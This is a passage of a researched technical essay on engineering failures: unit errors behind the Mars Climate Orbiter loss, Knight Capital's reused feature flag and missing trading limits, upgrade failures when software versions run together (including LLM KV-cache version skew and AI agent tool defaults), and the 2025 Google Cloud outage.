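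According to a secondary account of the loss, programmers adapted SM_FORCES from the Global Surveyor program, where the conversion factor of 4.45 was buried in an equation. When they replaced the equation to suit the new thrusters, they reportedly lost the conversion with it. The Board's description of the root cause does not mention this, so it remains unconfirmed here, but it is plausible because an unexplained number in a formula is easy to mistake for a property of the old thruster. If the account is true, the old program was correct and the fault came from an incomplete adaptation, whereas the Ariane software failed without any change. Giving the number a name, such as `NEWTONS_PER_POUND`, would have made its purpose clear to the next programmer.

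### Checking units automatically

A software tool can check the units in a calculation. The programmer or the tool assigns a unit to each variable, and the tool tracks the units through the calculation. Multiplying metres by metres gives square metres, and dividing metres by seconds gives metres per second. Adding metres to square metres is an error, whatever the numbers are.

*Artifact (software + dataset) for "Phys"*, the published files of a tool that checks units, contains an example from robotics. A programmer wants the straight-line distance √(x² + y²) but types a plus sign in place of a multiplication sign, so the program calculates √(x² + y + y). The code compiles and runs. When y is 2, it gives the right answer, because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. When x and y are both 10 metres, it gives about 11 metres instead of 14. A tester who chose small values could miss the error, but a unit checker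 would flag the addition of square metres and metres without running the program.

The obvious way to provide the units is to have programmers declare them. F# supports this, and C++ programmers can use the boost::units library. Declaring units takes work, especially in a large existing program, and few robot programmers do it. Among 3,484 public repositories of C++ code for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting the parts of a robot's software, only 18 used boost::units.

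In *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum argue that existing methods can burden developers unacceptably, and present Phriky-Units, a tool that needs no declarations. It relies on the standard messages that ROS components exchange, whose fields have defined units. Someone lists these units once, and the tool traces them through any program that uses the messages. It checked about 150 lines per second on a 2015 laptop.

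Phriky-Units found 357 inconsistencies in the same collection of 5.9 million lines of ROS code. They were in 211 repositories, or 6 per cent of the total. In three-quarters of cases, a program assigned values with different units to the same variable. The tool misses some inconsistencies because it cannot detect the units of variables that have no connection to a standard message, and it reports only high-confidence cases. But an inconsistency does not always cause a malfunction. If every part of a robot misuses a field in the same way, the robot may work well until someone adds a component that follows the standard. The 6 per cent figure therefore shows how common such mismatches are in code, but is little guide to how often they cause robots to fail.

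Many of the mismatches occurred at interfaces. A message type called Twist was involved in 41 per cent of them. Twist is meant to hold velocities, but some programmers used it for a change in position, or stored the robot's heading in a field meant for its rate of turn. A receiving component that followed the definition would misread those numbers, as JPL's software misread the impulses.

Later tools use more evidence to infer units. Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018) treat the link between a variable's name and its unit as a probability. A name such as `vel_x` makes metres per second likely but not certain. This lets a tool check variables that Phriky-Units would ignore, but a misleading name can cause it to infer the wrong unit. *SA4U* (2022) applies unit checking to drones and also uses information from the running machine, which helps to tell millimetres from metres.

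The two units in the Mars Climate Orbiter error, pound-force-seconds and newton-seconds, both measure impulse, so a tool would have had to check the size of the unit as well as the kind of quantity. Even then, checking each program separately might have found nothing, because SM_FORCES could have used pound-force-seconds consistently and the navigation software newton-seconds. The conflict arose in the file passed between them, where a number appeared without its unit. An effective check would have required the file to state the unit beside each value and the receiving program to reject or convert anything except newton-seconds. This would add a few characters per value. It would still depend on the sender writing the correct unit, and would have failed if a programmer had copied "N·s" from the specification without converting the number.

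Two quantities can also share a unit and mean different things. An area and the statistical variance of a position are both in square metres, and no unit checker would flag an error if a program added them. Some data has no physical unit. For example, language models represent text as embedding vectors, and two models can produce vectors of the same length whose numbers are not comparable.

Engineers can catch unit errors through measurement even when labels don't reveal them. After Mars Polar Lander was also lost, a JPL review board recommended in *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* that future missions verify their assumptions about small forces during flight, either by calibrating early in the journey or by using an onboard sensor such as an accelerometer. On Mars Climate Orbiter, a few test firings with the thrust pointing along the line to Earth would have shown speed changes more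 than four times as large as the file predicted, with months left to find the cause.

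## Knight Capital and the trading code reactivated by a reused flag

Knight Capital was an American broker and trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. This happened because Knight had given a new meaning to an old feature flag, a yes-or-no setting in its software, and one of its eight servers still applied the old meaning.

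The main public account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published in October 2013 as part of a settlement. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. John Allspaw, a specialist in running large web systems, warns in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that engineers should not treat the order as a full explanation. The SEC's job was to find breaches of its rules, and the order contains almost nothing about why Knight's staff thought their decisions were sensible at the time.

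### Parent orders, child orders and a missing count

Suppose a customer wanted to buy 500 shares. If no single exchange had 500 on offer at a good price, Knight's router, SMARS, could split the purchase into smaller orders and send them to exchanges and other trading venues. The customer's request is the parent order, and the smaller orders are its child orders.

An old SMARS function called Power Peg counted the shares that venues had already traded for each parent order, so that the router would stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In simplified form, its rule was to send another child order as long as F < Q, where Q is the number of shares the customer wants and F is the number traded so far. If Q is 500 and each child order is for 100 shares, F reaches 500 after five trades and the router stops.

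Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where a flag set to "yes" could still start it. In 2005 the firm moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS program to use it for another application, and accidentally disabled the count inside Power Peg. In the simplified rule, F now stays at 0 however many shares the router buys. Since 0 is less than 500, Power Peg would send child orders until somebody stopped it.

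Nobody retested Power Peg after the move, and the error did no harm for seven years because nobody used the function. It was a latent fault in dormant code, much like the railway firm's depot test after the brake interlock was removed. Another part of Knight's order system could still detect when a parent order was complete, but it did not report this to SMARS.

### One flag with two meanings

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to launch its Retail Liquidity Program (RLP), which offered small investors better prices, on 1 August 2012. According to *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (Gandel, 2012), the exchange intended the program partly to take business away from Knight. To let its customers take part, Knight wrote new code for SMARS. It planned to delete Power Peg, put the new code in its place, and reuse Power Peg's flag to switch that code on.

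This plan was safe only if every server had the new code before the first order with the flag set to "yes" arrived. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time on successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which left the same flag with two meanings:

| | Server with the old code | Server with the new code |
|---|---|---|
| What "yes" switched on | Power Peg | RLP code |
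| What happened to an order marked "yes" | Child orders continued after the parent was complete | The server handled the order correctly |
| Number of servers when trading opened | 1 | 7 |
| Number after the attempted repair | 8 | 0 |

Installing software in stages usually lets engineers notice a problem while it affects only a few servers. Knight installed the code over several days, but this probably gave it little protection, because the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August and customers had no reason to send RLP orders before then. All the servers began handling real RLP orders on the same morning.

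A new flag would have made the missed server much less dangerous. The old code would have had no instruction for it, so the server might have ignored the flag or rejected the order, and some customers might have missed a better price. Because Knight reused the old flag, the eighth server could read it, but the old code attached the wrong action to it. In their research on mixed-version failures, Zhang and colleagues call this type of failure a semantic error.

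### Why removing the new code spread the fault

Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the RLP code from the seven servers that had it. This rollback restored the old code, including Power Peg, while customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". If the router spread those orders evenly, one in eight reached Power Peg before the rollback and all of them did afterwards.

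A rollback normally helps because the old version has worked before. The old SMARS code had worked in July, when no orders carried the flag, but the engineers restored it while flagged orders were still arriving. They could have rolled back safely by first setting the flag to "no" on incoming orders, or by disconnecting SMARS from the market. If they had known which server was at fault, they could instead have copied the missing code to it.

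Allspaw considers the rollback a natural response to trouble after an installation, and the early accounts help explain why the engineers suspected the new software. A week later, Knight still described the problem as "related to the installation that day of trading software" in the regulatory filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). The new software was working, and the fault was on the server that lacked it. Staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. The SEC's order does not give the time of the rollback or the number of orders it affected, so its share of the loss remains unknown.

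### What happened in 45 minutes

The defective code processed 212 small parent orders from retail customers. They led to over 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In a press release, the SEC (2013) referred to 4 million orders, but not every order results in a trade. For each parent order, Knight completed an average of about 19,000 trades, totaling almost 1.9 million shares. It averaged about 1,500 trades a second.

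By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. Its own trading had helped to move the prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Wizzard Software, for example, had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). The NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, The Trade reported, so Knight had to honour most of its trades.

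Knight Capital first estimated its loss at $440 million. In its third-quarter results, it reported a trading loss of $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs. To survive, it raised $400 million on 6 August by selling investors preferred shares convertible into about 73 per cent of its common stock. It merged with a competitor, GETCO, the following July. The SEC's $12 million penalty was less than 3 per cent of the loss.

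### The warnings and checks that failed

Knight had a chance to find the error before the market opened at 9.30. Some customers had sent RLP orders for pre-market trading, separate from the 212 that later caused the damage. From about 8.01, the pre-market orders led an internal system to send e-mails that named SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these e-mails before 9.30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

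Anyone who knew that Power Peg was supposed to be gone could have inferred from seeing its name in the e-mails that a server still had the old code. Others may have found the word "disabled" reassuring. Allspaw asks whether the system had sent such e-mails before and whether the recipients trusted them. The SEC's order leaves both questions open. If similar messages arrived on ordinary days, staff could easily have dismissed these.

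The server without the new code was also easy to find before 1 August. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing software, but the SMARS group had none, and no second technician checked the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the events. Allspaw objects that reviews do not guarantee safety, citing Nancy Leveson's testimony that NASA spent $100 million a year maintaining the Space Shuttle's software and reviewers still found gaps. This is a good argument against relying on people to find every error in a program, but checking whether eight servers have the same files is much simpler, and a short program can do it.

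After the market opened, Knight's main protections did not catch the errors because the firm checked orders before they reached SMARS, and the errors arose inside that router. The customers' orders themselves were fine. A separate cap limited the price of child orders to within 9.5 per cent of the best market price, but it did not apply to orders that, like the 212 parent orders, arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction.

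No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. For the customer who wants 500 shares, such a control would add the shares already traded to those in child orders still waiting at the exchanges, and block any new child order that took the total above 500. Counting the child orders would not be enough, because a router may cancel an order at one exchange and send it to another. JC, a commenter on Allspaw's post, points out that cancellations, delays and broken connections make a router's records hard to keep accurate. That complicates the control, but a much cruder limit would also have caught a router that traded an average of nearly 1.9 million shares per small order.

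Knight's systems recorded the unwanted trades in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that they could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million position limit, but exceeding it did not stop SMARS. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources.

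Knight's monitoring program, PMON, showed positions only after the trades. It did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, so a person watching it had to remember each limit. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports during that morning's heavy trading. Knight had automatic stops for some strategies of one trading group, but had not connected one to SMARS.

The engineers therefore had to decide for themselves whether to disconnect the router, and Knight had no rule about when they should. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Staff knew that something was wrong but not how much it was costing, and cutting off SMARS would have interrupted service to customers, so disconnecting at once was a less obvious choice than it seems in hindsight. Allspaw (2019) compares this with the NYSE's decision to halt its own trading for several hours after a software fault in July 2015.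 He and three colleagues praised the exchange for accepting a smaller loss to avoid a larger one, but others criticised the halt as unnecessary. A rule agreed in advance would at least spare engineers from having to justify a shutdown that later looks excessive.

### The reused flag or the missing limits

One reading of the SEC's order is that reusing the flag caused the loss. Paragraphs 13 to 16 support this, because they trace the unwanted orders to the flag, which activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Paragraph 27 strengthens the case, because the rollback it describes spread the fault to the other seven servers. With a new flag, the old code on those servers would have been as harmless after the rollback as it had been in July.

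The SEC did not list the reuse of the flag among Knight's violations. In paragraph 41 of its order, it criticised the decision to leave Power Peg on the servers, the lack of a retest in 2005, the unchecked installation and the failure to monitor the e-mails. The accident would not have happened without the reused flag, but correcting any one of these other mistakes might also have prevented the loss. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a post on the finance blog jrvarma.in, calls the missing retest the biggest failure. There is a strong case for this, because a working count would have stopped Power Peg once each customer's order was complete, even on the wrong server.

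The other reading is that the missing limits turned a small fault into a large loss. Paragraph 3 makes the general argument that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Paragraphs 20 to 25 describe the gaps in Knight's controls, and paragraphs 37 and 38 explain how those gaps broke the SEC's market access rule. The rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set financial limits. Paragraph 41 connects the two readings, because it describes how the weak controls in SMARS made the earlier mistakes more consequential.

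By a rough calculation, stopping orders when the 33 Account reached its $2 million limit could have prevented most of Knight's loss. Knight's final long and short positions totalled about $6.65 billion. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its final positions, and the same percentage of $2 million is about $140,000. The real rate was surely uneven, and some further orders might have gone through before a stop took effect. But even a loss 100 times larger than this estimate would have been $14 million, compared with the actual $460 million.

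An earlier incident that involved no reused flag also supports this reading. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to generate real price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC found the same weakness in Knight's formal reviews, in which the firm listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

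The order's emphasis on limits partly reflects the law the SEC was enforcing. The blog post on jrvarma.in points out that Knight left Power Peg in place and skipped the retest years before the market access rule existed. It suggests that the SEC may have found it awkward to fine a firm $12 million over one uncopied file, and so added a long list of other failings. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* similarly notes that some findings about installing and testing code resemble the requirements of a different regulation, which the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted. Allspaw adds that words such as "reasonably designed" are easy to apply after a disaster; Knight had the same controls on 31 July, when they appeared adequate.

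These objections weaken the order as a judgement of Knight's conduct, but they do not affect the arithmetic. The blog post also objects that code called only by other code would not normally repeat earlier checks, and compares repeating them to making every routine in a program verify the customer's password again. The comparison does not fit well, because a second password check would only repeat the first, while the orders leaving SMARS did not exist when the earlier checks ran.

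Reusing the flag triggered Knight's accident that day, but most of the damage was due to the missing limits. The limits matter more to an engineer deciding what to fix, because they would also limit the damage from faults that nobody has thought of. Still, adding a new flag takes very little work, and the SEC's account contains no good technical reason to risk reusing the old one.

### Limits that work independently

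Power Peg originally had its own limit, a count of traded shares. The limit failed because the count was part of the same program, and engineers disabled it while changing that program for another purpose. A limit on a component's output is more reliable if it runs separately, like the thermal fuse in Kästner's toaster, and keeps its own records. JC argues that order routers must have independent "risk gateways" in addition to good software practices. The gateway can be simple because it does not have to find out why an order is wrong.

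Staff may be too slow to press a "kill switch", which cancels a firm's outstanding orders. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, studied Tyler Capital, a London firm that took reliability unusually seriously. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables it used to monitor its trading system in the United States. Staff followed a prepared procedure but took almost 30 minutes to use the kill switch. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time. The comparison is harsh, because Tyler Capital's trading was still working normally, and Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical failure. Still, they conclude that firms may need extensive automatic controls to support their staff.

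Automatic stops can also cause harm when many firms use them at once. During the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes. Delays at the NYSE made its public price data differ from the faster data that trading firms bought directly, and many firms' systems stopped trading as a precaution. This left fewer buyers in a falling market. US regulators concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant role, while later researchers cited by Min and Borch considered them a critical part of the crash. The danger would probably have been smaller at Knight, because a stop could have applied to SMARS alone, a router that normally handled only about 1 per cent of trading in listed US shares.

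The level of a limit matters as much as having one. If Knight had set an automatic firm-wide limit of $500 million, the same rough calculation suggests that SMARS would have reached it after about three minutes, with losses of around $35 million. Setting these levels is still a problem. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found firms with unreasonable credit and capital thresholds under the same market access rule.

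Regulators now face a similar question about AI agents that trade or make payments without a person approving each step. In a June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a human to approve every action "is unlikely to be realistic" (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). The Bank is considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI trading systems (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). A market-wide stop would guard against many agents reacting to the same event in the same way, which a limit on any one firm might not detect.

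## Upgrade failures when two software versions run together

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 study provides the fullest evidence on what goes wrong when old and new versions of a service's software interact. They examined 123 upgrade failures in eight open-source systems that store or process data across many machines. They counted only failures that need an upgrade to occur, which excluded bugs that also appear in a fresh installation of the new version.

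### Rare but severe

Zhang and colleagues searched the systems' public bug trackers for resolved reports containing the word "upgrade", picked cases at random and had at least two people analyse each one. The database Cassandra accounted for 44 failures and the file system HDFS for 38, together two-thirds of the sample.

Developers gave 38 per cent of the upgrade failures the top priority, "Blocker", compared with 10 per cent of other bugs. Two-thirds of the upgrade failures affected all or most users, compared with 24 per cent in an earlier study of failures in general. Of the 123 upgrade failures, 34 brought down the whole cluster of servers. Of the 112 whose reports named a version, 70 were discovered only after that version's release.

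The sample does not show how often upgrades fail. In an earlier random sample of 198 failures in distributed systems, only 7 were upgrade failures. The failures reported in bug trackers may also be more severe than usual, since an operator who solves the problem by going back to the old version may never report it.

In 77 of the upgrade failures (63 per cent), the two versions used different data formats or interpreted the same data differently. The data was in storage in about 60 per cent of these cases and in network messages in the rest. Most of the other failures arose when the upgrade procedure interfered with normal work. For example, an HDFS client waited 30 seconds for a server to restart, but an upgrade typically took longer, so the client treated the server as permanently unavailable. This could leave new data with too few copies.

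### Four ways for versions to misread each other

Software is backward compatible if it can read what older versions wrote, and forward compatible if it can handle what newer versions write. A full-stop upgrade needs only backward compatibility if nobody reverses it. A rolling upgrade generally needs both, because old and new servers exchange data.

A new server may send a message that an old one misreads. HDFS identified its kinds of storage by their position in a list, and developers inserted a new kind, NVDIMM, in the middle. Suppose the old list was disk, SSD and archive, numbered 0 to 2, and NVDIMM took position 2, moving archive to 3. When a new server sends 2 for NVDIMM, an old server reads it as archive. In Cassandra, developers changed the format of an identifier. Old servers that received the new format began updating their record of the database's structure, failed to read the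 identifier and got stuck, which stopped the whole cluster from working.

New code can also fail on data that old code stored. Mesos, which shares out computing work among machines, once saved its state without an ID field. A later version assumed that every saved state had one, and the upgrade brought down every worker machine. One new version of HDFS loaded the old record of the file system but left an internal index empty. It later saved a new record without the information missing from that index and could not load it again, so all the files were lost. An operator who checked the system right after the upgrade would probably have seen nothing wrong.

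After a rollback, old code may have to read data that new code wrote. Cassandra 4.0 could not start if the database contained tables in a certain old form, but it wrote log files in its own format before it failed. If an operator then went back to version 3.11.4, that version crashed on those logs, so neither version would run.

A default value can also change its meaning between versions. In Kafka, a system for passing streams of messages, an older client sent a request with the retention time set to "DEFAULT". The newer server parsed this correctly, but it was written on the assumption that nothing would use the expiry time in that case, so it left the value blank. This assumption was not built into older versions, and the system failed when it later used the blank value.

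Changed defaults also affect AI agents, in which a language model chooses which software tools to call. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested a GitHub tool that creates code repositories. If a call omits the "private" setting, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. A model given the description for version 1.4 can correctly omit the setting, but an ordinary call does not record which version's description the model was given. If the call reaches a server running 1.3, the server sends GitHub a request for a public repository. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Sol and an invented tool, Kim and Kang changed a default while 12 calls were waiting for permission, and the new default applied to all of them.

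### How many requests meet both versions

Let p be the fraction of servers that operators have upgraded, and suppose a request visits k servers at random. The chance that all of them are new is p^k, and the chance that all are old is (1 − p)^k. The chance that the request meets both versions is therefore:

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

With half the servers upgraded, the chance that three visits reach both versions is 1 − 1/8 − 1/8, or 75 per cent. With seven of eight upgraded, as at Knight Capital, it is 1 − 343/512 − 1/512, or about 33 per cent. If the upgrade proceeds at a steady pace, the chance for k visits averages (k − 1)/(k + 1) over the whole upgrade.

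| Servers visited | Half upgraded | Seven-eighths upgraded | Average over the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 22% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 74% | 82% |

Upgrading most of the servers therefore helps less than one might expect when each request visits many of them. The formula applies when each visit picks a server independently. If the three visits must go to different servers and one of eight is old, the chance of reaching the old one rises slightly, to three in eight.

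Using both versions is harmless unless they exchange something they interpret differently, and sometimes only one direction of exchange is dangerous. Kim and Kang put two old and two new GitHub tool servers behind a router that chose among them at random. For each call, the router chose one server to supply the tool's description and one to carry out the request. If both choices are even and independent, half of all calls mix versions, but a private repository becomes public only when a new description is followed by an old server, which happens in a quarter of calls. "Sticky" routing, which kept each session on one server, removed the mismatch.

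Such failures are hard to diagnose because they come and go depending on which servers respond, as they did with Cloudflare's partly upgraded database in November 2025. The formula also leaves out stored data. A record that a new server writes may reach an old or rolled-back server a week later.

### Changing a format in stages

The usual remedy is to teach every server to read both forms, then start writing the new form, and remove the old one last. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, gives the example of a service that switches its stored data from XML to JSON, two text formats:

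| Version | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | XML | XML |
| 2. Prepare | XML and JSON | XML |
| 3. Activate | XML and JSON | JSON |
| 4. Clean up | JSON | JSON |

Each version can run alongside the one immediately before or after it, but not with one two steps away. If operators go straight from version 1 to version 3, the first upgraded servers write JSON that the servers still on version 1 cannot read. If they go from 2 to 4, the upgraded servers cannot read the XML that the servers still on version 2 write. Old data stays in XML even after every server writes JSON, so operators must convert all of it to JSON before installing version 4.

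A server that misses the "prepare" step still runs version 1 when the others reach version 3. Many installation tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, so the engineer checked every server at the end of each step. Amazon usually waits a few days between "prepare" and "activate", because after "activate" it can roll back to version 2 but not to version 1.

The same method works for changes that do not look like format changes. Suppose two servers each send a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and a new version sends it every ten. A server still running the old version closes the connection when it receives no signal for more than five seconds. Operators can avoid this by first setting every server to wait ten seconds, and only then making the signals less frequent.

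Some changes need fewer steps. If servers ignore fields they do not recognise but keep them when saving a record, a new version can add a field immediately. Many systems also label data with a version number that tells software how to read it, but this number has to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe an HDFS release whose developers raised its format number from 19 to 31. Later versions treated any number above 24 as a sign that the file might use compression, which this release did not support, and they failed to read its files.

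### Testing the upgrade itself

Upgrade failures are fairly easy to reproduce. None of the 123 failures studied needed more than three servers, and close to 90 per cent occurred every time, regardless of timing. More than 80 per cent appeared between consecutive major or minor versions, so testers don't need to try every pair of versions. Half required only the operations in the systems' standard stress tests, with default settings.

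Zhang and colleagues built a tool, DUPTester, that runs existing tests during an upgrade. It found 20 new failures in four systems, and 14 of them crashed the upgraded server. A second tool, DUPChecker, compares the data format definitions in two versions without running them. It found 878 incompatibilities in seven systems, 700 of which would certainly cause a failure if the affected code ran. Zhang and colleagues report that developers confirmed close to 300 of these incompatibilities, but they also report that the HBase and Impala teams confirmed all of theirs, which total 468 in the paper's table.

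Both tools miss many failures. When Zhang and colleagues tried DUPTester on 15 failures from their own sample, it reproduced only 5, because the existing tests did not create the right data. DUPChecker examines only certain kinds of format definition, but most of the format failures in the study involved custom formats.

A test environment can also hide the problem if it never runs the two versions together. AWS describes one that had a single server per service and another where engineers upgraded all the servers at once to save time. Amazon now upgrades about half the test servers and runs realistic traffic through them, then completes the upgrade and reverses it in the same way.

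*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that generates its own test data. The tool found 15 previously unknown format bugs in Cassandra, HBase and HDFS, of which developers have confirmed eight. Six crash the cluster and four lose or corrupt data. UpFuzz runs the same queries on the old and new versions and compares the results, so it can also detect errors that cause no crash. In an older Cassandra bug, for example, a request for one row of a table could return two after an upgrade from version 2.2 to 3.0. This happened only if someone had deleted the table's last column and the row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block, a combination few people would think to test.

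DUPTester missed most of the 15 bugs. But UpFuzz has so far tested only full-stop upgrades on small clusters, so it would not find the failures that occur when old and new servers exchange messages. Amazon's half-upgraded test environment still tests for those failures more directly.

### Systems that different teams upgrade

A staged format change assumes that one team controls both the reader and the writer. Cloud services often combine systems from separate projects, each with its own release schedule. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) studied failures in which two systems each met their own specifications but did not work together. They found 11 such failures among 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft Azure and AWS. These outages lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes.

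In one failure at Google, a monitor that was no longer registered reported a resource usage of 0 for the system that handles user IDs. A separate quota system took this as the expected load and cut the ID system's resources, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail. The 0 was in a valid format, but it reflected a missing measurement rather than a lack of demand.

Public reports contain little technical detail, so Tang and colleagues also analysed 120 such failures among seven open-source systems. About half involved data, 32 per cent involved configuration or monitoring, and 17 per cent involved control functions such as scheduling. In one case, HDFS reported the size of compressed files as −1, but the data-analysis program Spark did not allow negative file sizes. Spark's developers changed it to accept −1, which left the developers of any other program that reads HDFS files to discover the convention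 themselves. Of the 115 failures with a code fix, 46 were fixed this way, by adding a check or better error handling without repairing the interaction.

Only 6 per cent of Spark's integration tests involved another system, and each used one fixed version of it, which might differ from the version that operators run. Tang and colleagues wrote data through Spark or the database system Hive and read it back through various interfaces of both systems. This simple test exposed 15 discrepancies, even though developers had already fixed many earlier ones. Repeating it for every pair of systems and versions would take a lot of work, but the code that connects two systems is usually a small part of each program, so testers can start there.

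### Old and new models in service together

Version skew also affects the servers that run language models. When a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Servers store these results in a key-value (KV) cache so that later requests that begin with the same text can skip the calculation. The results depend on the model's weights, but Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* that three common connections to shared caches label the results with only the text and the model's name, not the version of the weights. During a rolling upgrade, a new model can therefore use the old model's results without triggering an error.

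To measure the harm, Song and colleagues trained pairs of models to classify reviews in opposite ways and let one read the other's cache. Accuracy fell from 89 to 75 per cent for a model with half a billion weights and from 95 to 90 per cent for one with 7 billion. At 32 billion, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. This is a much harsher test than an ordinary update, because the two models give opposite answers. When a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions shared a cache, the second model reused the first one's cached results on 18 of 20 prompts, but its accuracy stayed at 94 per cent.

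Some operators may want to reuse an old cache because it saves time. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, asked models to find a value in a text of 32,000 tokens. GLM-5.3 scored 91 per cent with its predecessor's cache and 86 per cent with its own. Using the old cache lowered an updated Qwen3-30B model's score from 55 per cent to 13 per cent. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731's overall score from 26 per cent to 31 per cent, but the model lost 13 of the 49 answers it had got right with its own cache while gaining 24 others. Reuse may therefore be safe for a particular pair of models, but operators have to test that pair and check individual answers as well as the average.

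It is safer to add the weight version to the cache's label. Song and colleagues did this, and in their tests the longer label changed the time to retrieve a stored result by no more than 0.34 milliseconds. The version must identify the weights themselves, because a label based on a file's name and location stays the same when someone replaces the file's contents.

Pinterest uses a similar label for the models that rank its advertisements. One model turns users and items into embedding vectors, and a second model on other machines uses the vectors to calculate a score. According to *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (Su, Bai and colleagues, 2025), engineers first install the new scoring model but leave it inactive, and then install the new embedding model. Each vector carries a version number that directs it to the matching scoring model, and engineers remove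 the old pair last. Like Amazon, Pinterest prepares the reader before the writer. But engineers cannot make the old scoring model work with new vectors by adding a few lines of code, so Pinterest has to keep two complete models running during the change.

Keeping stored data for both versions can take a lot of resources when the data is large. The *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that stores a cache of each user's past behaviour. A fully retrained model may not be able to use the existing caches, and rebuilding them for all users can take much longer than loading the new weights. Users therefore stay on the old model until their new caches are ready. Operators must also keep the old caches up to date, or keep enough recent data to update them, because a rollback would return users to the old model.

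## The 2025 Google Cloud outage and code that no test had run

Google Cloud rents computing services to other organisations, including access to Google's Gemini models. On 12 June 2025 many of these services rejected customers' requests because a program they all relied on was crashing in every region. Google had installed the faulty code two weeks earlier, one region at a time, and had seen no problem. According to its incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, the code had never run before the outage.

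### Two weeks without a failure

Before Google Cloud acts on a request, it checks that the sender has permission and is within its quota, the amount of use Google allows. A program called Service Control does much of this work. Each region runs its own copies, which read the quota policies from a database in that region.

On 29 May Google added a feature to Service Control for extra quota checks. The new code would run only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout. The code had no feature flag, so engineers could not turn it on gradually, starting with Google's internal projects.

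At about 10.45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, Service Control's databases received a new policy with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, so installing the code in stages gave no protection against the bad data. Service Control read the policy and ran the new code, which tried to read data through a null pointer, which points to no data. The code had no error handling for this case, so the program crashed, restarted and crashed again.

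Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned the feature off everywhere using its built-in off-switch, which they called a "red button". The largest regions took longer to recover. In us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Service Control had a second latent fault, which was harmless until many copies restarted at once. It did not wait a random and increasing time between attempts, which programs can do to avoid such a rush.

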